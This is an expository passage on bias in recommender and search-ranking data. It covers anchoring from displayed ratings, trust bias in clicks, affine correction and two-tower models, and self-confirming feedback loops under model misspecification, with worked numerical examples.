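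If people take a menu as evidence of what is worth choosing, they should rely on it more when it improves. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users that tested improvements to the recommender. The improvements increased total viewing and users' reliance on recommendations. They also moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, which people are less likely to know about already. These results are what we would expect if users had learned how far to trust their menus. But a better menu also contains more titles worth watching, so people would pick from it more often even if they didn't treat an offer as a recommendation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that quality affects reliance, but much weaker evidence that it does so by changing how far users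 trust the menu.

### Displayed ratings and preference pollution

A predicted rating that people saw earlier can still affect the rating they give after watching something, even though by then they have their own experience to go on. A service therefore can't count on avoiding the endorsement effect by asking for ratings afterwards.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this in three laboratory experiments, in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In two of them, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched it, and rated it immediately. Their ratings shifted towards the number they had seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to a value they have just seen. In the third experiment, which looked at individual participants, the shift grew steadily with the size of the change to the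 prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people treated the number partly as information.

In a later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues put the average effect at about 0.35 stars for each star by which experimenters changed the prediction, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experimenters have found the effect with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. They have found it both when they invented the predicted ratings and when they raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions.

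Preference pollution is the effect of a recommendation on the rating a user later gives. A recommendation is meant to influence what people choose to watch, but most designers assume that once someone has watched a film, her rating depends only on how much she liked it.

Suppose a subscriber would rate a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the service shows her a prediction of 4. If this raises her rating by 0.35 stars, she reports 3.35, and the service measures its error as 0.65 stars instead of 1. The error looks about a third smaller than it is, and the service trains on the inflated rating in the next round. Propensity weighting can't remove this distortion or the endorsement effect.

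It is less clear why this happens. Someone rating a film she saw a year ago may be unsure how much she liked it and settle on a value near the displayed rating. Faulty memory cannot be the whole explanation, since the effect also occurs with programmes people have just finished. People may also match one star scale to another, but an experiment with songs casts doubt on that as a full account. Participants had to listen to a sample of each song, which they could actually buy, and then name a price between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they answered in cents rather than stars.

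The payments make it unlikely that participants were just careless with a rating scale, but they don't show that a higher prediction made the song more enjoyable. Someone who has heard a short sample could reasonably take a high prediction as evidence that she will come to like the song, and pay more for that reason. The prediction seems less informative once she has watched a programme to the end, but it might have put her in a better mood to enjoy it. Her rating would then accurately report how much she enjoyed the programme, but be a poor guide to how much she would have liked it without seeing the prediction.

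A test after a delay might help distinguish an effect on the report alone from a lasting change in taste, because the effect on the report would probably fade sooner. Adomavicius and colleagues write that most studies had measured only immediate effects. In the MovieLens experiment, participants stated their second expectation on a later visit, with no predicted rating on the screen, and their expectations had barely moved. This could mean that a number has less influence when it is out of sight. But the MovieLens survey asked about films people had not seen, and the laboratory studies asked about things they had just watched, so the results are not directly comparable.

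### Averages and personal predictions

A displayed rating can be a prediction for one person or an average of everyone's ratings. An average is a good guide to whether a phone charger works, but not to whether a particular person will laugh at a joke.

People don't seem to distinguish very carefully between a rating predicted for them and an average rating. In their review, Adomavicius and colleagues describe an experiment with jokes in which high numbers of either kind raised participants' own ratings by similar amounts. Showing both did not double the effect, but the personal prediction then had more influence than the average, so participants paid some attention to what the numbers meant.

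When tastes differ, relying on an average leaves some people worse off. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned money according to how well their choices suited them. When everyone ranked the products the same way, ratings raised earnings by helping people find better products. When there were two kinds of consumer, average ratings left mean earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever kind the early ratings favoured, which depended partly on chance.

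### Lists without ratings

Many services offer a list with a title such as "top picks for you" instead of showing predicted ratings. Researchers call this a top-N list because it contains the N items with the highest predicted scores. The experimenters compared lists they identified as top picks with lists they did not, and showed predicted ratings with some of the lists. They could not test these lists by replacing good recommendations with bad ones, because a list of somebody's worst matches would not be believable.

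When the list included predicted ratings, participants' later ratings shifted in the usual way. Without the predicted ratings, they did not discernibly shift, whether the list was personalized or made up of items popular with everyone. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that preference pollution comes mainly or entirely from showing the predicted rating as an explicit number.

This is fairly convincing evidence against a large effect of the label, because the same research detected the effect of numbers on lists. A small effect could have gone undetected. An experimenter can raise or lower a predicted rating by a star or more, but can only include or omit a label. Participants may also assume that any list from a recommender contains things they are predicted to like.

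The result also concerns only what people say after they have tried something. The label could have no effect on a member's rating of a film and still be the reason she picked it. The MovieLens experiment can't show whether the label affected choices, because it always showed the label and the predicted rating together. Randomly showing some members top picks without ratings, and others the same films with ratings but under a neutral heading, would separate the two signals. Keeping the films in the same place on the page would make members equally likely to notice them.

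A service that learns from star ratings would do better not to show users its predicted ratings. Changing how it displays them reduces the effect somewhat, but no display that the researchers tested removed it. Netflix now shows a "percent match" and asks for a thumb up or down, which at least puts the prediction and the answer on different scales. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest testing whether this works.

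Hiding the scores helps less when a service learns from clicks or viewing, because an option's position on the menu may be enough to influence what users pick. This happens in search engines, where users trust highly ranked results even though no scores are shown.

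## Correcting logged choices for users' trust in the system

Search engines are good for studying this trust because a researcher can reorder the results without changing their content. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked Cornell University students to use Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

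In the first phase, 34 students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more. This may have been because Google put the better result first. To check, the researchers recruited another 22 students and sent their searches through a program that showed some of them Google's normal order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that results had been rearranged. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

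The table covers the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results, and gives the number of those clicks that went to the first:

| Judges' opinion | Normal order | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First result is better | 19 of 20 | 15 of 16 |
| Both are equally good | 9 of 10 | 11 of 14 |
| Second result is better | 5 of 7 | 10 of 17 |

If order made no difference, the better result would get the same share of clicks in either position. With the normal order, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it came first and 2 of 7 when it came second. These numbers are small, and each student contributed several pages, but the pattern was the same in the swapped condition. Students didn't follow the order blindly, though, because when the list was reversed they read more of it, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.7 to 4.0.

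Trust may not account for all of the first result's advantage. In the first phase, when students clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time. The eye tracker missed some glances, but many students evidently took the top result without comparing it with the next one. They may have trusted Google, or they may have read from the top and stopped at the first result that looked good enough, which is closer to an exposure effect.

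The strength of the effect also depends on who is searching. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated a version of the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its usual place and about 55% when moved to second place, still more than the result above it. Position mattered, but relevance predicted clicks much better. Most of the students were studying library and information management or related subjects, and the researchers suspect that their courses had made them more careful.

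Joachims and colleagues proposed a simple way to avoid the problem. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the program records only that she prefers the third to the second. She has gone against the ranking, so trust in it can't explain her click. In the first phase, these preferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, compared with 90% agreement between two judges. But every such preference favours a lower result over a higher one. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a program trained on them tends to reverse the existing order.

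### A click model that includes trust

The 2016 method of Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel assumes that a user clicks a result if she looks at it and it is relevant. Agarwal and colleagues replace the second condition. In their model, she clicks if she looks at the result and it *seems* relevant, and how easily it seems relevant depends on its rank. For a result at rank *k* with relevance *r*, the probability that it really is relevant to the user, the chance of a click is:

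P(click) = e_k × [s_k × r + t_k × (1 − r)]

Here e_k is the chance that she examines the result, s_k is the chance that a relevant result seems relevant once she examines it, and t_k is the chance that an irrelevant one does. If s_k is 1 and t_k is 0 at every rank, this reduces to the older model.

They fitted the model to logs from the search boxes in Gmail and Google Drive, and it predicted clicks better than the older model. Users recognized relevant documents nearly as well at low ranks as at high ones. Most of the errors came from users taking irrelevant documents near the top to be relevant, so in these logs trust mostly added clicks to those documents. In a later approximation of these estimates, s_k falls only from 0.98 at rank 1 to 0.94 at rank 5, while t_k at rank 5 is a fifth of its value at rank 1.

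### Why weighting cannot remove the extra clicks

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, rearranged the formula into a straight line:

P(click) = a_k × r + b_k, where a_k = e_k × (s_k − t_k) and b_k = e_k × t_k

The term b_k is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result at rank *k*. Propensity weighting divides clicks by a number, which can undo multiplication but can't remove an added term like b_k.

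Suppose everyone examines the result at rank 1, where relevant and irrelevant results seem relevant with chances 0.95 and 0.4. Half of users examine the result at rank 2, where the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. This makes a_1 = 0.55 and b_1 = 0.4, and a_2 = 0.4 and b_2 = 0.05. The search engine has put a page of relevance 0.3 above a page of relevance 0.5:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.3 | 0.5 |
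| Click rate | 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.565 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Click rate divided by examination | 0.565 / 1 = 0.565 | 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Subtract b_k, then divide by a_k | 0.165 / 0.55 = 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |

Weighting clicks by examination narrows the gap but leaves the worse page ahead, so a search engine that learned from the weighted clicks would still rank it above the better one. Collecting more clicks would increase the engine's confidence in that ranking without correcting it.

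Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no better weights exist by considering two equally relevant pages, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 2. The pages' weighted click rates should be equal, whatever their relevance. In the example, if both pages have relevance 0, their click rates are 0.4 and 0.05, so the divisor for rank 1 has to be 8 times the divisor for rank 2. If both have relevance 1, the rates are 0.95 and 0.45, and the divisor for rank 1 has to be 2.1 times as large. The correct weights therefore depend on the pages' relevance, which is what the search engine is meant to estimate.

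One exception is when moving up a rank multiplies s_k and t_k by the same factor. In the example, moving from rank 2 to rank 1 multiplies s_k by 1.06 and t_k by 4. Vardasbi and colleagues argue that real users will almost never meet this condition. Weighting also gives the right order if s_k and t_k don't vary with rank, since every page then gets the same unearned bonus. It therefore works even when users make mistakes, as long as they make them equally often at every rank.

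Agarwal and colleagues had already noticed that weighting by examination was not enough, so they multiplied each weighted click by s_k / (s_k + t_k), the chance that a result which seems relevant really is, if half of all results are relevant. In live tests at Google, this produced better rankings than weighting by examination alone. It also orders the pages in the example correctly, with scores of 0.40 and 0.45. But it is still a weight, so it must fail in some cases. If the second page had relevance 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would score 0.38, and the worse page would rank first again.

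### The affine correction

The last row of the table shows the correction that Vardasbi and colleagues propose. It is called affine because it combines a multiplication with an addition. If a_k and b_k are right, the corrected click rate equals the relevance on average, because (a_k × r + b_k − b_k) / a_k = r.

The program applies the correction to every logged showing of a page. At rank 1 in the example, a click counts as (1 − 0.4) / 0.55 = 1.09, and a non-click counts as −0.73. If 1,000 people see the page, 565 clicks and 435 non-clicks add up to 300, or 0.3 per person. At rank 2, a click counts as 2.38 and a non-click as only −0.13. A page in a trusted position therefore loses a lot when people don't click on it. Ordinary weighting can't penalize the page this way because it gives non-clicks a value of zero.

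Vardasbi and colleagues tested this on two large collections of search queries, from Yahoo and Microsoft, in which experts had labelled the relevance of each page. They simulated up to 8 million clicks by users who followed the model. A ranker trained on uncorrected clicks stopped improving after about 300,000. With more than a million clicks, the affine correction beat every form of weighting they tried. The ranker trained with it came close to one trained on the true labels when examination fell off gently down the list, and was still improving at 8 million clicks when examination fell off steeply. On small logs, the correction did no better than weighting and sometimes slightly worse, because its estimates are noisier.

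The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so the test shows that the method works with a realistic amount of data but gives no evidence that real users behave this way. The main evidence that they do is the fit to Google's logs.

### Where a_k and b_k come from

With relevance labels for its results, a search engine could calculate a_k and b_k from the log. The click rate of irrelevant results at rank *k* is b_k, and the click rate of relevant ones is a_k + b_k. Usually it has no such labels, so it has to estimate relevance and trust from the same clicks.

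Agarwal et al. and Vardasbi et al. both use expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating the hidden facts and updating the model. Suppose the program's current estimates are the numbers in the example, including a relevance of 0.3 for the page at rank 1. If a user clicks the page, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it was relevant to her to 0.3 × 0.95 / 0.565, or about 0.50. If she doesn't click, the probability falls to about 0.03. After doing this for every result in the log, the program recalculates the click rates of relevant and irrelevant results at each rank, counting a page with probability 0.50 as half relevant. It also refits its predictions of relevance from the pages' features, since most query-page pairs are too rare to estimate individually. It repeats these steps until the numbers barely change.

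Shuffling the results at random is enough to estimate examination in the older model. The newer model has two unknowns per rank, so shuffling is not enough, because it gives only one average click rate for each rank. Comparing the click rates of individual pages at different ranks gives more information. In principle, this can put pages in the right order, but it can't determine their absolute relevance.

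### What happens if they are wrong

The corrected score of a page will be off by this amount on average, where the hats mark the estimated values:

error = [(a_k − â_k) × r + (b_k − b̂_k)] / â_k

Suppose the program underestimates a_1 by 0.15 in the example, using 0.40 instead of 0.55. The page at rank 1 then scores 0.41 instead of 0.3, which is still below 0.5. If the program underestimates b_1 by 0.15 instead, the page scores 0.57 and the pages are in the wrong order again. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) analyses this weakness and proposes an alternative.

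In the simulations by Vardasbi and colleagues, estimated values of a_k and b_k worked nearly as well as the true ones, although the estimates were not very accurate. The best version of their method got b_k about right but underestimated a_k at every rank except the first. This suggests that estimating b_k accurately matters more. One reason is that if every a_k is wrong by the same factor, all the scores are scaled together and their order doesn't change.

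Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, observes that real services usually set a minimum value for the propensities so that no single click counts too heavily. They deliberately reintroduce some bias to make the estimates steadier, and the effect is generally large. Experiments on supposedly unbiased methods commonly set a minimum too.

Oosterhuis also proves that methods that correct each click by a fixed formula can be unbiased only if the click rate is an affine function of relevance. This condition excludes some plausible behaviour. When Joachims and colleagues reversed Google's list, students clicked results that were less relevant on average, even among clicks in the top five places. An affine function with two fixed numbers for each rank can't describe users whose clicks depend on the quality of the surrounding results, or users who trust the search engine for some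 questions and not for others.

### Learning relevance and bias together

Many companies skip the separate correction and train one model to learn both things at once. The most common design is the two-tower model, which Airbnb and Yandex have used for search and YouTube for video recommendations. It consists of two neural networks. The relevance tower scores a page from its content and the query, and the bias tower produces a score from circumstances such as rank or the type of device. The model adds the two scores and converts the total into a click probability:

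P(click) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(relevance score + bias score))]

This is the logit model for a choice between clicking and not clicking. The bias score adds to utility, just as a "top pick" label added 0.5 in the film service. It combines the effects of examination and trust. After training, the company discards the bias tower and ranks pages by relevance score alone.

Engineers noticed that two-tower models trained on clicks from a company's existing ranker seemed to get worse as that ranker improved. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) identified two separate causes.

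The log may not contain enough information to tell relevance from bias. Suppose one page always appears at rank 1 and gets clicks 56.5% of the time, and another always appears at rank 2 and gets clicks 25% of the time. On the logit scale these rates are 0.26 and −1.10. If the bias at rank 1 is set to zero, the first page has relevance 0.26. If the bias at rank 2 is −1, the second page has relevance −0.10 and is less relevant than the first. If the bias is −2, it has relevance 0.90 and is more relevant. Both versions predict the clicks perfectly, so no amount of data from this ranking can show which page is more relevant.

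Some pages have to appear at more than one rank. If the same page sometimes appears at rank 1 and sometimes at rank 2, for example because the service swaps results at random, the change in its clicks shows the difference in bias between those ranks. Not every page has to move, as long as one page links ranks 1 and 2, another links ranks 2 and 3, and so on until all the ranks are connected. The model can then recover all the scores up to a constant, which doesn't affect the order.

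Hager and colleagues prove that the model can compare similar pages at different ranks as if they were one page that had moved, if the pages have nearly the same features and the relevance tower gives similar pages similar scores. This works less well as the number of features grows, because fewer pages are close matches. It also becomes harder when the bias tower has more inputs. For example, five ranks, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations, all of which need to be linked.

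### How a good ranker amplifies errors

The other cause is a misspecified model, which cannot represent how users behave. If a two-tower model has the right form and the log links all the ranks, the existing ranker has no effect on the estimates, however good it is. Hager and colleagues show that the ranker does affect the estimates when the model makes systematic errors that are related to where the ranker places items.

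A common way for this to happen is that the old ranker knew something the new model doesn't. Suppose half of a site's pages are good, with relevance 1, and half are bad, with relevance −1. The old ranker can tell them apart, perhaps through a business rule that nobody wrote down, but they look identical to the new model. Each list has one page of each kind, and being at rank 2 lowers a page's score by 0.69. The new model has to give all the pages the same relevance, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks between the ranks to bias:

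| How often the good page is first | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Estimated penalty for rank 2 (true value 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random order) | 50% | 37% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 68% | 20% | 2.18 |
| 100% | 73% | 16% | 2.69 |

The missing information causes only a small error when the order is random, but with a good ranker, the model counts the ranker's skill as position bias and makes the penalty three or four times too large. Correcting clicks with this penalty overcompensates pages that appear low on the list. For example, if the company used the penalty of 2.69 to correct the clicks on another page that has relevance −1 and always appears at rank 2, it would conclude that the page has relevance 1.

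Hager and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a million search sessions. They tried a relevance tower that was too simple to capture the users' tastes, one that had only 100 of the old ranker's 136 features, and an old ranker that sorted pages by the experts' own labels. In all three cases, the less random the ranking was, the further the estimated bias was from its true value. A ranker built to put the worst pages first distorted the estimate just as much, so the error comes from consistent placement rather than from the ranker's quality.

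The third case casts some doubt on the original observation. Several earlier simulations had sorted pages by expert labels, which no model could fully predict from the features. When Hager and colleagues replaced this sorting with a ranker trained on the features, the decline was much smaller. The decline is still a concern for companies with undocumented ranking rules, but the simulations that raised this concern probably exaggerated it.

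Trust may be another source of misspecification. In a two-tower model whose bias tower takes only the rank as input, moving up a place adds the same amount to every page's score. But in the example with a_k and b_k, moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds about 2.5 for an irrelevant page and 3.1 for a relevant one, so no single number fits both. Hager and colleagues simulated users who followed the two-tower formula and left other kinds of user to future work, so it is unclear how much a good ranker would amplify this error.

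They first recommend fixing the model and checking whether its prediction errors are related to where the old ranker placed things. Adding features helps with this but makes it harder to find the close matches between ranks that are also required. If the errors remain, the company can weight each result by the inverse of its probability of appearing at that rank, much as menu weighting does for people who saw different menus. In the table, this would turn the second row into the first and lower the estimated penalty from 2.18 to 0.55. Weighting removes the amplification but not the original error. It cannot help with the last row, because the log contains no case where a bad page came first.

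## How a wrong estimate confirms itself

In the search examples, the program learned from a log that an existing ranker had already produced. On a running service, the estimate also determines the next menu, so a wrong estimate can shape the data that should have corrected it.

Suppose a film service shows two films, A and B, to a group of subscribers with identical tastes. They prefer B, whose true utility is 0.5 higher. The service puts a "recommended" badge on the film it currently rates higher, and the badge adds 1 to that film's utility. (The experiments at MovieLens and Cornell suggest that such effects exist, but the size here is invented.) The program that learns from the picks fits a logit model with one utility per film and no term for the badge, so it is misspecified.

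If the service initially favours A, A has a utility of 1 and B has 0.5, so subscribers pick A 62% of the time. The program estimates that A is better by 0.5, and the badge stays on A. If the service initially favours B, A has a utility of 0 and B has 1.5, so subscribers pick B 82% of the time. The program then correctly ranks B higher, but it estimates the gap as 1.5, three times its true size.

The belief that A is better is a self-confirming estimate, meaning a wrong estimate that leads the program to compose menus that produce choices consistent with it. More data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. After 10,000 picks with the badge on A, the usual 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from 0.46 to 0.54, while the true value is −0.5. Checking the predictions against new picks doesn't reveal the error either, because the program predicts that 62% will pick A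 and 62% do.

### When the badge outweighs the true gap

Let *d* be B's true lead and *b* the pull of the badge. With the badge on A, the picks show A ahead by *b* − *d*, so the mistaken estimate that A is better survives if *b* is larger than *d*. If *b* were only 0.3, subscribers would pick A 45% of the time even with the badge. The program would then estimate that B is ahead and move the badge to B, and B's share would rise to 69%. A correct estimate that B is better survives however strong the badge's pull is, because the badge adds to B's true lead.

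Chance alone can start the error. Suppose the service begins with no data, counts the picks, and badges whichever film is ahead, with no badge for a tie. The first pick goes to A 38% of the time. Once A is one pick ahead, it has a 39% chance of staying ahead forever, compared with 78% for B in the same position. The badge may switch between the films several times, but it ends up permanently on A in 23.5% of cases.

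A program with a term for the badge could estimate both the true gap and the badge's pull if the log included choices with the badge on A and choices with it on B. B's measured lead is −0.5 when A has the badge and 1.5 when B has it. The average of the two is the true gap, *d* = 0.5, and half the difference is the badge's pull, *b* = 1. But if the badge has always been on A, every combination in which *b* exceeds *d* by 0.5 fits the log equally well. Placing the badge at random some of the time would supply the missing comparison.

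The example assumes that the badge's pull is the same for everyone and never changes. Real subscribers might try A on the service's advice, find it disappointing, and trust the next badge less. If the pull fell below 0.5, the picks would start to favour B and the error would correct itself. So the error lasts longest where people can't easily tell that the advice was poor, for instance because they never watch the other film.

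### When the pull depends on the score

Now suppose the service displays a predicted score for each film instead of a badge, and a film's pull is proportional to its score. If *x* is B's estimated lead, the display adds *k* times *x* to B's true lead. The next estimate is then

new *x* = *d* + *k* × old *x*

With *d* = 0.5, the estimate changes like this from one round of retraining to the next:

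| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.2, worse start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −1.90 | −3.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.78 | −3.22 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.50 | −1.64 | −3.36 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −1.46 | −3.54 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | −1.26 | −3.74 |
| Long run | 1.00 | rises without limit | rises without limit | falls without limit |

When *k* is 0.5, the estimate settles at 1.0, twice the true gap, even though it started with the wrong sign. Setting the new and old values equal gives the general formula for where it settles, *d* / (1 − *k*). Subscribers then pick B 73% of the time, as the program predicts, although only 62% would pick it without the scores. At *k* = 1, the estimate grows by 0.5 every round and never settles. Above 1, it grows without limit in either the positive or negative direction, depending on where it started.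 In practice, a maximum score would stop the growth, but by then nearly everybody might be picking the same film.

An estimate with the wrong sign can persist when the service gives one film a badge, but not when it shows proportional scores and *k* is below 1. A film with a tiny estimated lead still gets the whole badge, whereas a tiny lead in the scores influences choices only slightly, so the true preference outweighs it. Showing scores to one decimal place is therefore safer in this respect than naming a single winner.

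The calculation assumes that tastes and *k* stay fixed, that each round has enough picks for chance not to matter, and that the program learns only from the latest round. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a more general form of the same recursion. In its example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. The watch time is a stable part, such as the quality of the video, plus a multiple of the platform's prediction. The result doesn't depend on how often the platform shows each video, as long as every video still appears in the data.

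Hardt also allows *k* to differ between videos, which can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one video is truly worth 1.0 more than some fixed alternative, and its *k* is 0.2. Another is worth 0.8 more, but people know less about it and rely on the score, so its *k* is 0.5. The estimates settle at 1.25 and 1.6, so the worse video ranks higher.

One remedy is to penalize large scores when fitting the model, which statisticians call regularization. With a penalty of strength δ, the program divides each new estimate by 1 + δ. If *k* is 1.2 and δ is 1, B's estimated lead settles at 0.625 from any starting value, including the one from which it had fallen towards minus infinity. The penalty also restores the order of the two films in the last example, at 0.56 and 0.53, because smaller scores have less influence. But the size of the scores then depends on the penalty, so they no longer measure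 how much people prefer one film to another.

Two rounds of retraining are also enough to recover the true gap. In the first column of the table, the estimate rises by 1.5 and then by 0.75. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, which is *k*, so the true gap is −0.5 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. This method works only while the estimates are still changing by more than the sampling noise. If tastes changed between the two rounds, the ratio would no longer equal *k*.

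Researchers call this wider field performative prediction, because the predictions affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it has the smallest possible error on the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that retraining is guaranteed to reach a unique stable model if the measure of error is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For the displayed score, this condition is met when *k* is below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model isn't necessarily the best one to deploy. An estimate of 1.0 for a true gap of 0.5 is stable only in the sense that the service no longer detects any error.

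### Estimating the feedback in real ratings

The settled estimate is also the sum of *d* from true preference, *kd* from the first display of that preference, *k*²*d* from the second, and so on. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) uses a sum of this kind to estimate how far recommenders had influenced some well-known ratings datasets. In its model, a pattern of tastes with true strength σ appears in the ratings with strength σ / (1 − ασ²), where α reflects how often people follow recommendations. With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67, but one of strength 0.9 appears as 4.7, so feedback exaggerates the dominant tastes most. The paper recovers the original pattern by solving the formula for σ.

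They then scored each collection by how far the observed ratings differed from the recovered ones. Two sets of joke ratings scored 0.04 and 0.05, Netflix scored 0.27, and three versions of MovieLens scored between 0.28 and 0.38. A music experiment scored 0.15 when people were strongly exposed to others' choices and 0.11 when they were weakly exposed. This is some evidence that the score measures real influence.

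However, the method assumes the sum converges. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions prevent the recommender's effects from dominating. The scores therefore can't establish that *k* is below 1 on Netflix or anywhere else, and they could also reflect other departures from the model.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Economists studied self-confirming beliefs long before recommender systems were common. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) considers players who repeatedly play a game and learn from what they see. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens when everyone plays this way. They may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. A diner who wrongly believes that a new restaurant is bad will never go there, so nothing she sees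 will contradict her.

A film that never appears on a menu is in the same position as the restaurant. The badge example fits the definition less obviously, because the service gets plenty of data about both films. But it never observes how people choose when B has the badge. A service that estimates the badge has no effect expects 62% to pick A in that case too, so it has no reason to give B the badge and discover that the true figure is 18%.

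Some experimentation does not solve this if the program has no term for the badge. Suppose the service puts the badge on its favourite 90% of the time and on the other film 10% of the time. If the favourite is A, subscribers pick A 58% of the time overall. The program then estimates that A is better by 0.32, so the wrong film remains the favourite even after thousands of trials of each placement. A program with a term for the badge would get the right answer from the same log.

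*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) develops a theory for learners like this, whose models can't represent the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are the best fit, among the models she considers, to the data her actions produce. The best fit is the model with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning that it loses the least log-likelihood on average by being wrong. If one of her models is correct but others fit the same data equally well, the definition reduces to self-confirming equilibrium.

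One of their examples is an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then sees another performance. The two performances are independent, and neither praise nor criticism has any effect, but the instructor expects the second performance to equal the first plus some effect of the feedback. If the instructor praises every above-average performance, the praised performances will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the ones that follow will average at the mean. The instructor concludes that praise lowers performance by 0.8 standard deviations and, by the same reasoning, that criticism raises it by 0.8. The instructor might then start criticizing slightly above-average performances too. The instructor has plenty of experience with both kinds of feedback, but doesn't account for the fact that luck in one performance doesn't carry over to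 the next.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such a learner's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle, or determine which equilibrium it will reach if there are several.

### Why Thompson sampling can still lock in a wrong model

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) answers these questions for Thompson sampling, a common learning method. The program assigns each candidate model a probability, draws one model at random with those probabilities, and acts as if that model were true. It then uses the result to update the probabilities. The method is attractive because the program automatically tries different actions when several models remain probable. It is known to work well when one of the candidate models is correct.

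They study two models that recommend different actions, both of which may be wrong. The outcome depends on which model the evidence favours, on average, under each action. The badge example can illustrate all three possibilities. Suppose the candidate models are "A is better by 0.5" and "B is better by 0.5", and the service badges whichever film the drawn model prefers. B is still truly better by 0.5.

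| Effect of the badge | A's share with the badge on A | B's share with the badge on B | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 62% | 82% | Self-confirming |
| Adds 0.3 | 45% | 69% | Uniform dominance |
| Subtracts 1 | 18% | 38% | Self-defeating |

In the self-confirming regime, each model's own action produces evidence for it. The program eventually becomes certain of one model, and early luck helps determine which. In the uniform-dominance regime, the evidence favours the same model whichever action the program takes, so the program settles on that model. The rule that *b* must exceed *d* separates these two regimes.

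In the self-defeating regime, each action produces evidence against the model that recommended it. This could happen if subscribers took the badge for a paid promotion and avoided the film. When the program leans towards B, it badges B more often, people pick A, and the program starts leaning towards A. Dai and colleagues prove that its beliefs then keep fluctuating however much data it collects.

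The random draws don't prevent lock-in, because Thompson sampling experiments only while the program is uncertain, and here the program becomes certain for a bad reason. In the first row of the table, every pick of A adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the A model, and every pick of B subtracts 0.5. With the badge on A, the average change is +0.12 per pick. After 100 such picks, odds that started even will typically be about 200,000 to 1. The program will then put the badge on B about once in 200,000 occasions, and less and less often after that.

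A program that locks in the wrong model loses the full difference in value between the two actions on every later occasion. In the self-defeating regime, it keeps losing part of that difference, since it takes the worse action some of the time. The direction of the evidence depends on the world and the candidate models. Dai and colleagues find the same pull towards or away from certainty under rules other than Thompson sampling that also base actions on the program's beliefs and keep giving each action some chance.

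With more than two models, some may drop out while belief keeps shifting among the others. All of them can remain only if the evidence can balance across the whole set. If the directions of the evidence were random and symmetric, the chance of this would be 2 to the power 1 − *m* for *m* models, or 1 in 512 for ten. This suggests that belief rarely keeps shifting among many models forever, although real errors are unlikely to be random in this way. The analysis also covers only a finite list of models, whereas most recommenders adjust continuous scores.

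### Errors from something the program cannot see

A hidden cause can have a similar effect to the badge example, where the program ignores something it could easily record. Suppose a website attracts older visitors when consumers are feeling optimistic, and optimistic people click on more banners. A program with no data on optimism will attribute the extra clicks to age. It will then show a banner mostly to older visitors, and learn about it mostly from them.

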